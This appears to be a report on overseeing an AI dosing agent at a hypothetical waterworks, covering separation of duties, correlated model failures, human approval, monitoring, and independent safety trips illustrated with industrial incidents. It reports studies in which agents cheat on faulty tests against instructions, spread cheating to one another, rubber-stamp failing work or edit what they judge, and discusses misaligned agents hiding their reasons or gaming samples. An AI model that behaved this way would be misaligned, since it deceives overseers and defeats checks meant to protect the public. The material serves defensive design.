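The strictest form of the principle comes from nuclear work. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes a rule that two or more people are always present wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow it, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version. Doel 4 has applied the two-person rule to all sensitive operations since the sabotage.

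The rule assumes that two people seldom make the same mistake or conspire. Suppose 1 in 1,000 workers would sabotage a plant if they could. If managers pair workers at random, about one pair in a million will consist of two saboteurs. Such pairs are much more likely if workers choose their own partners. The second person must also understand the task, because a security guard who watches an engineer load a new PLC program cannot tell whether the program is sound.

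A small plant may not have enough staff to separate duties this way. If the waterworks has one operator on duty at night, managers may be tempted to use a second agent instead of a second person.

### The May 2026 guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) and its partners released on 1 May, recommends this kind of substitution for some decisions. It is mainly about agents built on language models in ordinary IT systems, though its intended readers include operators of critical infrastructure. It sorts the risks into five classes:

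| Risk class | What it covers | Hypothetical example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Too much access, stolen or imitated identities | The agent can still change alarm limits because staff never removed its installation access |
| Design and configuration | Insecure setup, weak separation between systems | The server checks permissions only at start-up, so a suspended agent keeps its access |
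| Behaviour | Loopholes, deception, manipulation by attackers | The agent doses properly only when a hand sample is due |
| Structural | Failures that spread between connected agents and tools | A forecasting agent invents a figure for water demand, and the dosing agent accepts it |
| Accountability | Decisions that nobody can trace or explain | Three agents contribute to a wrong dose, and staff cannot tell which one caused it |

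The classes overlap, so the list works better as a checklist than as a way of classifying incidents. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's broad access and approves payments. The guidance lists this under privilege, but the attacker got in through a connected tool, and the logs looked legitimate because they showed a trusted agent.

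The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating duties through roles such as "orchestrator", "reader" and "actuator", with clear boundaries and delegations that expire. They do not define the roles. At the waterworks, a reader could summarise the shift notes and laboratory results, an orchestrator could choose the dose, and an actuator could send the dose value without seeing the notes. This arrangement, like the designs that keep untrusted text away from actions, limits the effect of a hidden instruction but not of a false report. It also restricts access but does not require any of the three agents to check another's judgement.

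Under the guidance, several agents should approve a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action also needs a human's approval. Designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a human. They should classify actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and whether staff can reverse them.

The same document advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The six agencies therefore do not currently recommend using an agent to dose a town's water, however many approvals its operator adds. Their advice on having several agents give approval also does not cover which models those agents should run on, although the choice of models largely determines whether a second agent adds any protection.

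### Whether two agents count as two parties

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for safeguards that can fail for a shared reason, which they call common-cause failure. Suppose each of two agents gets a dosing decision wrong with probability p. A fraction β of those failures has a cause that affects both agents, such as an ambiguous sentence in the dosing procedure. The rest are independent. Both agents fail if the shared cause occurs, which has probability βp, or if each fails separately, so

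P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The table applies this to 8,760 hourly decisions a year, with p = 0.01. A single agent would make about 88 wrong decisions.

| Shared fraction β | Probability that both fail | Wrong decisions a year that pass both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 0.0090 | 79 |

A shared fraction of 10 percent makes joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be with independent agents. Better agents do not remove the problem. If p falls to 0.001, joint failure becomes rarer, but it is about 100 times as likely as it would be with independent agents.

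### How often models fail together

Two copies of the same model can fail on mostly the same tasks. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave 6,000 tasks to two copies of a small Mistral model, one of which handed its work to the other. The copies failed 39.4 and 37.2 percent of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 percent of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3 percent. When at least one copy failed, both failed 90 percent of the time.

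Replacing one copy with a model from another vendor reduced this overlap to 79 percent. Among pairs of different models, sharing a vendor had no consistent effect on the overlap. These results give a β of about 0.95 for two copies and 0.88 for models from different vendors in the formula above.

Those values probably overstate the problem for a plant. The models failed more than a third of the tasks, and a task too hard for both models is a shared cause of failure. The second agent could also inherit errors from the first, although Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar pattern when the agents worked separately. Estimates of overlap also depend on how researchers score the answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on 41 questions. Under one scoring method, most of the models failed together on 47 percent of the questions that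 at least one model got wrong. Under another, the figure was 14 percent. The errors were positively correlated under both methods.

Using the two most accurate models may not help much either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

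Such agreement can make a majority vote wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

Voting works better when the voters have similar ability and make different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same program. AI agents wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

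The human programmers in 1986 also made the same mistakes as one another, so two people are not fully independent either. Ron and colleagues traced many of the agents' shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. At the waterworks, an unclear dosing procedure could mislead two agents or two operators, and rewriting it would help agents and operators alike.

The plant can also reduce overlap by controlling what the second agent reads. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a separate checker helps only if it does not inherit the first agent's interpretation, for instance by reading its reasoning. The checker at the waterworks should therefore receive the readings and the proposed dose, but not the first agent's explanation. An outside reviewer does not guarantee independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that two organisations can be technically,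 managerially and financially independent and still license the same model.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Two agents that can see each other's work may also learn bad habits from each other. Vaid tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 percent of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Their instructions forbade using tricks to pass it and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified.

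Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, cheating spread among agents even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated too. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterwards. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82 percent copied one that the record showed as accepted.

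Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

These results vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid inserted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often agents would start cheating at an industrial plant.

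A second agent assigned to check the one at the waterworks could pick up its bad habits, particularly if both read a log of accepted doses. Starting each decision in a new conversation should help. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

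### When another checker reduces safety

An additional checker can make a plant less safe even if it never copies anything. Sagan made this argument about people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of September 2001 had led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. He described three ways in which more guards could backfire:

- A new guard may be an insider who can defeat the whole system, as a fire in one extra engine can bring down an aircraft. Sagan called this a common-mode error.
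- Guards may make less effort because they expect their colleagues to act, which he called social shirking.
- An organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

The conclusion depends heavily on how strong these effects are. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard stops 75 percent of attacks, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn used a percentage reduction instead of subtracting a fixed number of points. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

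| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the percentage reduction was more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces with no sign that each guard's effectiveness falls to zero. He added that a larger force can make each guard more effective, because guards who expect to lose may run away. But there was no public data on the size of these effects, and Bunn proposed measuring them in mock attacks.

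In another reply, *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) questioned the comparison itself, considering redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security and preferring an approach based on risk analysis. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a simulation. Common-mode error made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking added to this effect. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself but left the system more exposed to an insider. The simulation relies largely on Sagan's assumptions, so it shows that his argument is consistent, but not that real guards behave this way.

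AI checkers provide more direct evidence. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided software tasks among an agent that planned, one that did the work and one that verified it. Across 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. In a separate test with three models, verifiers approved 49 percent of the 1,083 failing submissions on which they gave a verdict. Some approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the working agent's claim that it had finished.

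The experiment also compared roles set by instructions with roles enforced by permissions. Final pass rates were similar, but verifiers tried to edit the work they were judging 256 times under instructions alone and 72 times under enforced permissions. Telling a verifier not to change the dose is therefore a weak control, and the waterworks should give it an account that cannot change the dose.

Sagan's argument about shirking applies most clearly to the person at the end of the chain. Suppose an operator working alone catches 90 percent of wrong doses. The plant adds an agent that catches half of them first, and the agent's misses are independent of the operator's. If the operator stays as careful as before, only 5 percent of wrong doses get through. If the operator relaxes and catches 75 percent of what remains, 12.5 percent get through, more than the 10 percent that got through without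 the agent. The agent improves safety only while the operator catches more than 80 percent of the wrong doses it misses.

### The human approver

A human reviewer does not share the model's training, but needs time to check its proposals. Suppose one operator supervises six waterworks during an eight-hour shift, and each plant's agent proposes a dose every hour, for a total of 48 proposals. Reading the trends for two minutes per proposal would take 96 minutes, and checking each proposal for ten minutes would take the entire shift.

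Even with enough time, people tend to trust an automated recommendation over their own observations, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A small human study in *TeamBench* is consistent with this. Participants working alone took a median of 11 minutes and six recorded actions per task, while those paired with two agents took three minutes and two actions. Of the 17 people paired with agents, 16 approved the result, although the work met only 79 percent of the requirements on average. Kim and colleagues ran only 40 sessions, and participants chose their own way of working, so the study does not show that the agents caused the quick approvals.

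Approval easily becomes routine when an agent is usually right. If the waterworks agent makes one bad proposal in 1,000, an operator who reviews eight proposals per shift sees a bad one about once every 125 shifts. The rest of the time, approving without looking does no visible harm. Regular drills with wrong proposals can counter this habit. If one proposal in 50 is a deliberate error that the system will never carry out, the operator sees one roughly every six shifts.

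Operators who never choose a dose also lose the ability to judge one. Suppose a fifth of the waterworks' operators leave each year and their replacements have always worked with the agent. After five years, about two-thirds of the staff have never dosed the water without it. They could still approve the agent's doses, but they would have little basis for refusing one.

Having the operator enter a dose before seeing the agent's proposal is one remedy for both problems. If the two doses differ by more than 0.1 mg/L, the operator investigates. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits a few important decisions better than 48 a shift. For routine doses, operators could keep their skills by running the plant without the agent one day a week.

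### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires human oversight of some of these systems. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias as a tendency they should remain aware of. Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

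The Act does not require a person to approve every action. Its only two-person rule concerns remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It is also uncertain whether a dosing agent is a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers health, which seems to cover the agent. But an explanatory passage describes safety components of infrastructure as protecting it without being necessary for it to function, and a waterworks cannot function without dosing.

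These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category. On that timetable, an EU waterworks has about another year to prepare.

### Who does what at the waterworks

The waterworks can divide each change into four steps and assign them according to the stakes. In this example, a dose change is routine if it stays within 0.2 mg/L of the last value an operator confirmed.

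| Step | Routine change, 2.0 to 2.2 mg/L | Large change, 2.0 to 2.6 mg/L | Change to the PLC's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Agent | Agent | Engineer, or an agent working offline |
| Check | Fixed program tests the range, rate and age of the readings | The same program, then an operator with a hand sample | A second engineer, using a simulator |
| Approval | Managers approve the limits in advance | Duty operator | Operations manager |
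| Execution | Fixed program passes on the number | Fixed program passes on the approved number | An engineer loads it with a second person present |

The fixed program both checks and carries out routine changes. This is acceptable because it has no discretion, but anyone who can edit the program must not be able to approve its limits without a second person. A fixed program and a language model also have few causes of failure in common, although a false chlorine reading could still cause errors in both.

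An operator's approval of a large change should cover only one specific dose and expire after a short time. Otherwise the agent could get approval for 2.6 mg/L and then send 3.0. If no operator responds, the program can raise the dose to 2.2 mg/L and keep calling them, which gives the town some protection if the river really has turned muddy.

A second agent could review routine proposals, and any it disagrees with would go to the operator. Its agreement should never replace an approval, so the plant benefits from the errors it catches without depending on it to catch them all. The operator should not see that the second agent agreed, since this would encourage quick approval.

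Changes to the control program can usually wait until enough staff are present, so the night operator does not need the power to approve them. But any operator should be able to restore the last confirmed dose alone and immediately, because waiting for a second person could prolong the harm that separation of duties is meant to prevent.

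## Monitoring an agent's actions

At the example waterworks, nobody approves a routine dose change before it takes effect, so staff have to find the bad ones soon afterwards. They can watch the commands the agent sends, the reasons it gives for them, and what happens to the water.

### Commands, reasons and the physical process

Commands are the easiest to monitor, because every setpoint passes through the supervisory server. But a single command rarely shows why it was sent. A request for 2.4 mg/L looks the same whether it came from someone using the agent's stolen password, from a note planted to mislead the agent, or from the agent's sound judgement about a muddy river.

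Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. An agent misled by a planted note will probably mention the note in this reasoning. The reasoning is less reliable evidence if the agent is compromised, because the attacker may control what it writes, or if it is misaligned, because it may leave out its real reason. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

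Monitoring the physical process can detect harm regardless of its cause, as long as the measurements do not pass through anything an attacker controls. But it detects harm late and does not show why it happened.

| Agent | Commands | Stated reasons | Physical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | Changes at odd times, or an account that reverses its own changes | Unreliable, but a command with no reasons at all suggests stolen credentials | Shows the wrong dose |
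| Manipulated | Look normal if they stay within the limits | Often name the planted note; look sound if the readings were false | Exposes false readings, if the measurement is independent |
| Misaligned | A pattern over many days, such as lower doses between samples | May omit the shortcut | Shows what the agent's targets leave out |

Comparing the three is more useful than watching any one of them. Suppose the agent writes that it is holding the dose at 2.0 mg/L, and the server confirms this, but the chlorine container loses 1.5 kilograms in an hour instead of the expected 1. The fault is then probably in the analyser, the pump or the PLC. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to flag gaps between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, and to use several independent monitors to check its reports against system logs.

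### What a usable record contains

An investigator may have to reconstruct a decision weeks later. Besides the separate identity and the timestamped inputs and outputs that CISA advises operators to log, the record should show who or what approved the command and how the process responded. One entry at the waterworks might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
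| Identity | Dosing agent, model version 14 | Login server |
| Inputs | Analyser at 2.0 mg/L; shift note that filter 2 is out of service | The program that fetches data for the agent |
| Command | Setpoint from 2.0 to 2.2 mg/L at 03:00 | Supervisory server |
| Approval | Routine change, within limits that managers approved | The fixed program that checks the dose |
| Process response | Pump from 1.0 to 1.1 kg an hour; analyser at 2.2 mg/L by 03:10 | PLC |

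The record must include copies of what the agent read, because someone may later edit or delete an input such as a shift note. It must also include the agent's command, because rerunning the agent may produce a different one.

The agent writes none of these log entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical software-updating agent with broad write access. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and destroys evidence without any harmful aim of its own. The agencies recommend keeping agents where they cannot write to logs, and having a person review any request to delete records before it is carried out.

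The record still has to include the agent's stated reasons. A separate program can collect them and add them to an append-only log, labeled as the agent's own account so that later readers don't mistake them for established fact.

A plant like this should be able to store the agent's records easily. If each hourly decision involves 200 kilobytes of text, a year's records take up less than 2 gigabytes. Reading them is much harder. Nobody will go through 8,760 entries, so staff need software to pick out the few that deserve attention.

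### Oldsmar, 2021

A case in Florida shows that staff can prevent harm from a dangerous change without ever learning who made it. On 5 February 2021, an operator at Oldsmar's water treatment plant saw someone raise the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye), which the plant uses to control acidity. The setting went from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million, according to Good Morning America. The operator immediately changed it back.

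*21-015 Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021) attributes the change to a remote user who had access for three to five minutes. Someone had also connected briefly that morning, but this caused no concern because supervisors often logged in remotely. An embedded agent is constantly active, so its harmful actions can also be mistaken for routine ones.

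The plant had safeguards besides the operator's attention. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said at the time that acidity alarms would have alerted staff (ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021)). The water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the public. The sheriff said that it went to holding tanks first and that a second chemical check would have caught the problem (PBS's *Hack exposes vulnerability of cash-strapped U.S. water plants*). None of these safeguards required anyone to know who had changed the setting. The example waterworks has less time to catch such a change, because its water spends only 30 minutes in a tank after dosing.

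The authorities first treated the event as an attack. Within a week, the FBI, CISA and others blamed "unidentified cyber actors" in a statement (The Washington Times, 2021). But in April 2023 the FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023).

Braithwaite, who had by then left his post, called the incident a "non-event" and said the FBI had concluded that the employee credited with catching the change had probably made it himself (CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*). The FBI did not confirm this account, and its failure to confirm an intrusion does not prove that there was none. The sheriff's office said the case was still open.

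An information-sharing centre for the water industry had suggested early on that the cause might be a typing error. If an operator meant to replace 100 with 111 but left the last two zeros in place, the setting would read 11,100. A record that reliably distinguished input at the plant's own keyboard from input in a remote session could have resolved much of the uncertainty. Plants that let an agent share an engineer's account could face the same uncertainty after an incident, with the agent as another possible cause.

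### Behavioural baselines

Software that looks for suspicious commands needs a definition of normal behaviour. Engineers can use a behavioural baseline, a statistical description of what the agent usually does. Suppose its hourly dose changes over three months have a standard deviation (a measure of their usual spread) of 0.05 mg/L. The monitor could flag any change larger than three standard deviations, or 0.15 mg/L. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 0.27 percent of normal ones will exceed this threshold, causing about 24 false alarms a year.

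A baseline for the chlorine dose alone can be misleading, because the right dose depends on the river. A better baseline would use the margin, normally 0.4 mg/L, between the dose and the amount of chlorine the water will lose before it reaches the last tap.

| Situation | Expected loss | Dose | Margin | Dose baseline | Margin baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | No alarm | No alarm |
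| Muddy river, agent responds | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | False alarm | No alarm |
| Muddy river, agent does nothing | 2.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | No alarm | Alarm |

In the last row, the agent has failed to act, so there is no command to flag. The chlorine will run out before the water reaches the last tap. As with the dose limits, the estimate of chlorine loss must not come from the agent.

Slow changes, such as the earlier drift of 0.01 mg/L a day, need a different test. Engineers can add up each day's departure from the normal margin. The total is 0.45 after nine days and 0.55 after ten, so an alarm set at 0.5 would sound on the tenth day, while the dose is still 1.9 mg/L. In practice, engineers would subtract a small allowance each day so that ordinary variation does not accumulate.

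The normal margin in this test must stay fixed. If the software recalculates it from the last 30 days, the normal margin will fall as the agent reduces the actual margin. Engineers should change the normal margin only after reviewing a new version of the agent or a lasting change in the plant.

An attacker who copies the agent's usual actions can also stay within the baseline. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss someone using an agent's stolen identity until a confirmed anomaly appears.

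### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful commands are rare. Suppose a utility runs the dosing agent at 14 plants, which together receive about 10,000 commands a month, and one of these is harmful. The detector catches 99 percent of harmful commands and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The probability that a flagged command is harmful is

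P(harmful | flagged) = (0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 0.01

The utility therefore gets about 100 false alarms for each true one. Catching 99.9 percent of harmful commands would hardly change this ratio. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would lower it to about ten to one, but that may be difficult without missing more harmful commands.

Staff would have time to check a hundred alarms a month, or about three a day. The greater danger is that they stop checking carefully after the first fifty turn out to be false. CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error, and it advises operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

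Checking only the consequential commands raises the base rate of harmful commands among those checked. The table assumes that the detector always checks the harmful command.

| Commands checked each month | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| The 500 most consequential | 0.99 | 5 | 17% |
| The 100 most consequential | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |

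The result depends on how many of the harmful commands fall within the group of 100. If half fall outside it, the utility will leave about six a year unchecked. So engineers should not choose the group by the size of the change alone, because even a cut of 0.05 mg/L can matter if the water is already close to the legal minimum or someone is working on the dosing pump.

Small changes can go into a daily summary for each plant, which the detector checks for gradual drift. Fourteen plants produce about 420 summaries a month, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent adds about four false alarms a month. However, staff may learn of a harmful series of small changes up to a day late.

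### Compared with monitoring staff

The same arithmetic applies to screening employees. The best-documented example is the polygraph, which American agencies have used to look for spies among their staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the results of testing 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, with a polygraph assumed to be more accurate than the evidence supported.

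| Setting of the test | Employees who fail | Spies among them | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,606 | 8 | 2 |
| Strict | 41 | 2 | 8 |

The council judged both outcomes unacceptable for screening staff at American nuclear laboratories. It also found that the number of false positives per true positive depends far more on the base rate than on the test's accuracy or threshold. In one of its examples, a person who fails the test has an 81 percent chance of being deceptive if half of those tested are guilty, but only a 0.4 percent chance if 1 in 1,000 is. The same reasoning supports checking an agent's consequential commands first.

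The research behind polygraph screening was also poor. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, instead of the open-ended search for future spies that agencies wanted. Software that monitors employees' computer use has its own error rates, but the council stressed that its conclusions apply to any test of similar accuracy.

A plant can test a monitor for AI agents more directly than an agency can test its monitoring for spies, because the agency can't recruit real spies for a trial. Engineers can insert, for example, 300 harmful commands into a copy of last year's record and count how many the monitor flags. The test will still overstate how well the monitor detects real failures if they differ from the ones the engineers thought of.

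False positives also do less harm when the subject is an agent. The council warned that screening can damage innocent employees' careers and civil liberties, lower morale and drive away good staff. An agent has no career to damage and no recognised privacy interest, so the plant can record everything the agent reads and writes. But the record will also contain people's shift notes and the times at which they approved doses. If managers used it to judge how fast an operator works, they would be monitoring staff indirectly, and operators might write less in their notes.

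The waterworks should also suspend the agent first and investigate afterwards. The council advised agencies that use polygraphs to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. That order is too slow for an agent, because an investigation can take weeks and the agent may send its next command within a minute. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

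A plant can tolerate suspending an agent, unlike an employee, seven times a month over false alarms. If each suspension lasts half an hour, the plant loses three and a half hours of the agent's work a month. An operator has to choose the dose during each suspension, because even the last confirmed dose may be wrong if the river has just turned muddy.

### When the monitor fails

A monitor that stops working can look exactly like a plant with no problems. This happened on 14 August 2003, before a blackout spread across parts of the northeastern United States and Canada. FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, lost the software that alerted its control room to changes on the grid. U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* gives the sequence:

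| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls, and nobody in the control room realises |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and passes the stalled software to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major power lines touches a tree and shuts down |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The second line shuts down |
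| 15:41 | The third line shuts down |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |

FirstEnergy's computers had continued to collect mostly accurate data and send it to neighbouring organisations. At first, only the step that turned data into alarms had failed. An alarm system can be designed to warn of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function.

The backup did not help because it received the same stalled program. The computer staff received automatic pages when the servers failed but did not tell the operators. After the restart, diagnostic checks confirmed that the expected programs were running, but nobody asked the control room whether alarms were arriving. Some paper charts kept scrolling with a flat line that repeated the last valid measurement.

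Operators also discounted warnings from outside. When a neighbouring company, AEP, called about a line that had briefly shut down, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because it did not match his own system's data. Staff at a waterworks might likewise dismiss a resident's complaint that the water smells of chlorine if the agent's monitor shows no alarms.

American regulators later required a separate monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, approved in 2016, sets this requirement for the organisations that coordinate the grid's reliability, and NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* sets it for companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply with demand.

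The waterworks could test its monitor from end to end. Every ten minutes, a separate program would send the monitor a dummy command for 4.0 mg/L that cannot reach the PLC, and check that an alarm reaches the operator's screen. Software would clear these test alarms, so staff would be notified only when one is missing. If no alarm arrives within a minute, the program would call the operator and suspend the agent's write access. A monitor failure would then go unnoticed for about 11 minutes at most, compared with the 88 minutes that passed at FirstEnergy before anyone told the computer staff.

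The test program can also fail, so engineers can make the agent's write access depend on a confirmation from the program after every test. If the confirmations stop for any reason, the access expires and staff take over the dosing until they find the fault.

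## Safety systems outside the agent's reach

Monitoring protects a town only if someone responds correctly to an alarm. Plants with serious hazards also have safeguards that stop the process when it reaches a fixed limit, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a tired operator or a manipulated agent.

### Trips, interlocks and relief valves

Suppose the safety instrumented system at the example waterworks, which is separate from the PLC, cuts power to the dosing pump when chlorine reaches 3.5 mg/L. The agent may request at most 3.0 mg/L, so its ordinary work should not trigger the cutoff.

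Engineers call this kind of automatic stop a trip. An interlock instead blocks an action that could start an accident, such as running the pump while a technician has the pipe open. An interlock clears by itself once the danger has passed, but HSE advises that equipment stopped by a trip should normally stay off until someone resets the trip.

A hard-wired trip works without software. When the sensor opens an electrical contact, a relay releases and the pump loses power. To change the limit, someone has to open the cabinet, which an agent cannot do. A relief valve, which protects a vessel from excess pressure, is even simpler, because a spring holds it shut until the pressure forces it open.

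The most reliable safeguards do not have to act, such as a pump too small to overdose the water at the normal flow. A pump limited to 1.75 kilograms of chlorine an hour can add at most 3.5 mg/L at that flow. If the flow halved, the same pump could bring the dose to 7.0 mg/L, so the plant still needs the trip.

### What independence means

IEC 61511 is an international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), covers how these systems are designed, installed, operated and maintained. It requires engineers to assess whether a shared cause could make safeguards fail together, or fail along with the control system. Engineers must make such failures sufficiently unlikely, but the standard does not require complete separation.

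Separating the safety system from the control system also lets engineers change the control system freely and makes the safety system easier to validate, according to the 61508 Association (2023), a group concerned with safety standards. These advantages matter more with an agent, because its vendor may update it often. But the association reports that integrated control and safety systems are becoming more common.

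*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed a fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, requires a protection layer to be effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, the layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. An alarm without an operator who can stop the pump is therefore only part of a layer.

Besides wiring, safeguards can share power supplies, rooms, maintenance procedures and staff, all of which HSE lists. An agent that sets the chlorine dose could become another shared element if it also schedules the trip's tests or writes the calibration procedure for both chlorine sensors.

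CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, mainly because the models are unreliable and can invent plausible but false readings. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

An agent might recognise a danger that a fixed limit would miss, so the plant can let it call an operator or request a shutdown, as long as it can never prevent or delay a shutdown. False requests would cause problems, particularly at a waterworks, where stopping the pump also stops disinfection.

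### Buncefield, 2005

On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire was filling with petrol. A gauge sent the petrol level to a screen in the control room and was meant to trigger three alarms. At 3.05 am the gauge stuck, so the screen showed a steady level and the alarms stayed silent. An independent switch should have closed the valves and sounded its own alarm, but it did not work either.

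Petrol began to overflow at 5.37 am. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after 6 am. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

*Buncefield*, the regulators' account (COMAH Competent Authority), traces the switch's failure to a missing padlock. The padlock was meant to hold a test lever in its working position, but the contractor's staff apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

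The switch had its own sensor and means of stopping the flow. But the contractor that installed it also maintained the gauge, and the depot's managers failed to see that both were unreliable. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and each time the depot depended more heavily on a switch that could not work. Separate equipment would protect the waterworks just as poorly if nobody checked that the trip could stop the pump.

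### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower 52 metres tall. Its level instrument measured only a short section near the bottom, and its reading fell for hours while the tower filled. At 1.04 pm the screen showed 2.4 metres of liquid when the true level was 48 metres, according to the final report by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

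The tower's first high-level alarm had been active since 3.09 am, but operators often filled the tower past its alarm level during a restart, so the alarm did not seem unusual. A second, hard-wired alarm never sounded. The sight glass for checking the level had been unreadable for years, and the tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level.

Three relief valves eventually opened and protected the tower from excess pressure, but they released more liquid than the drum they discharged into could hold. The liquid shot out of the drum's stack, which was open to the air, and fed a series of explosions and fires. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

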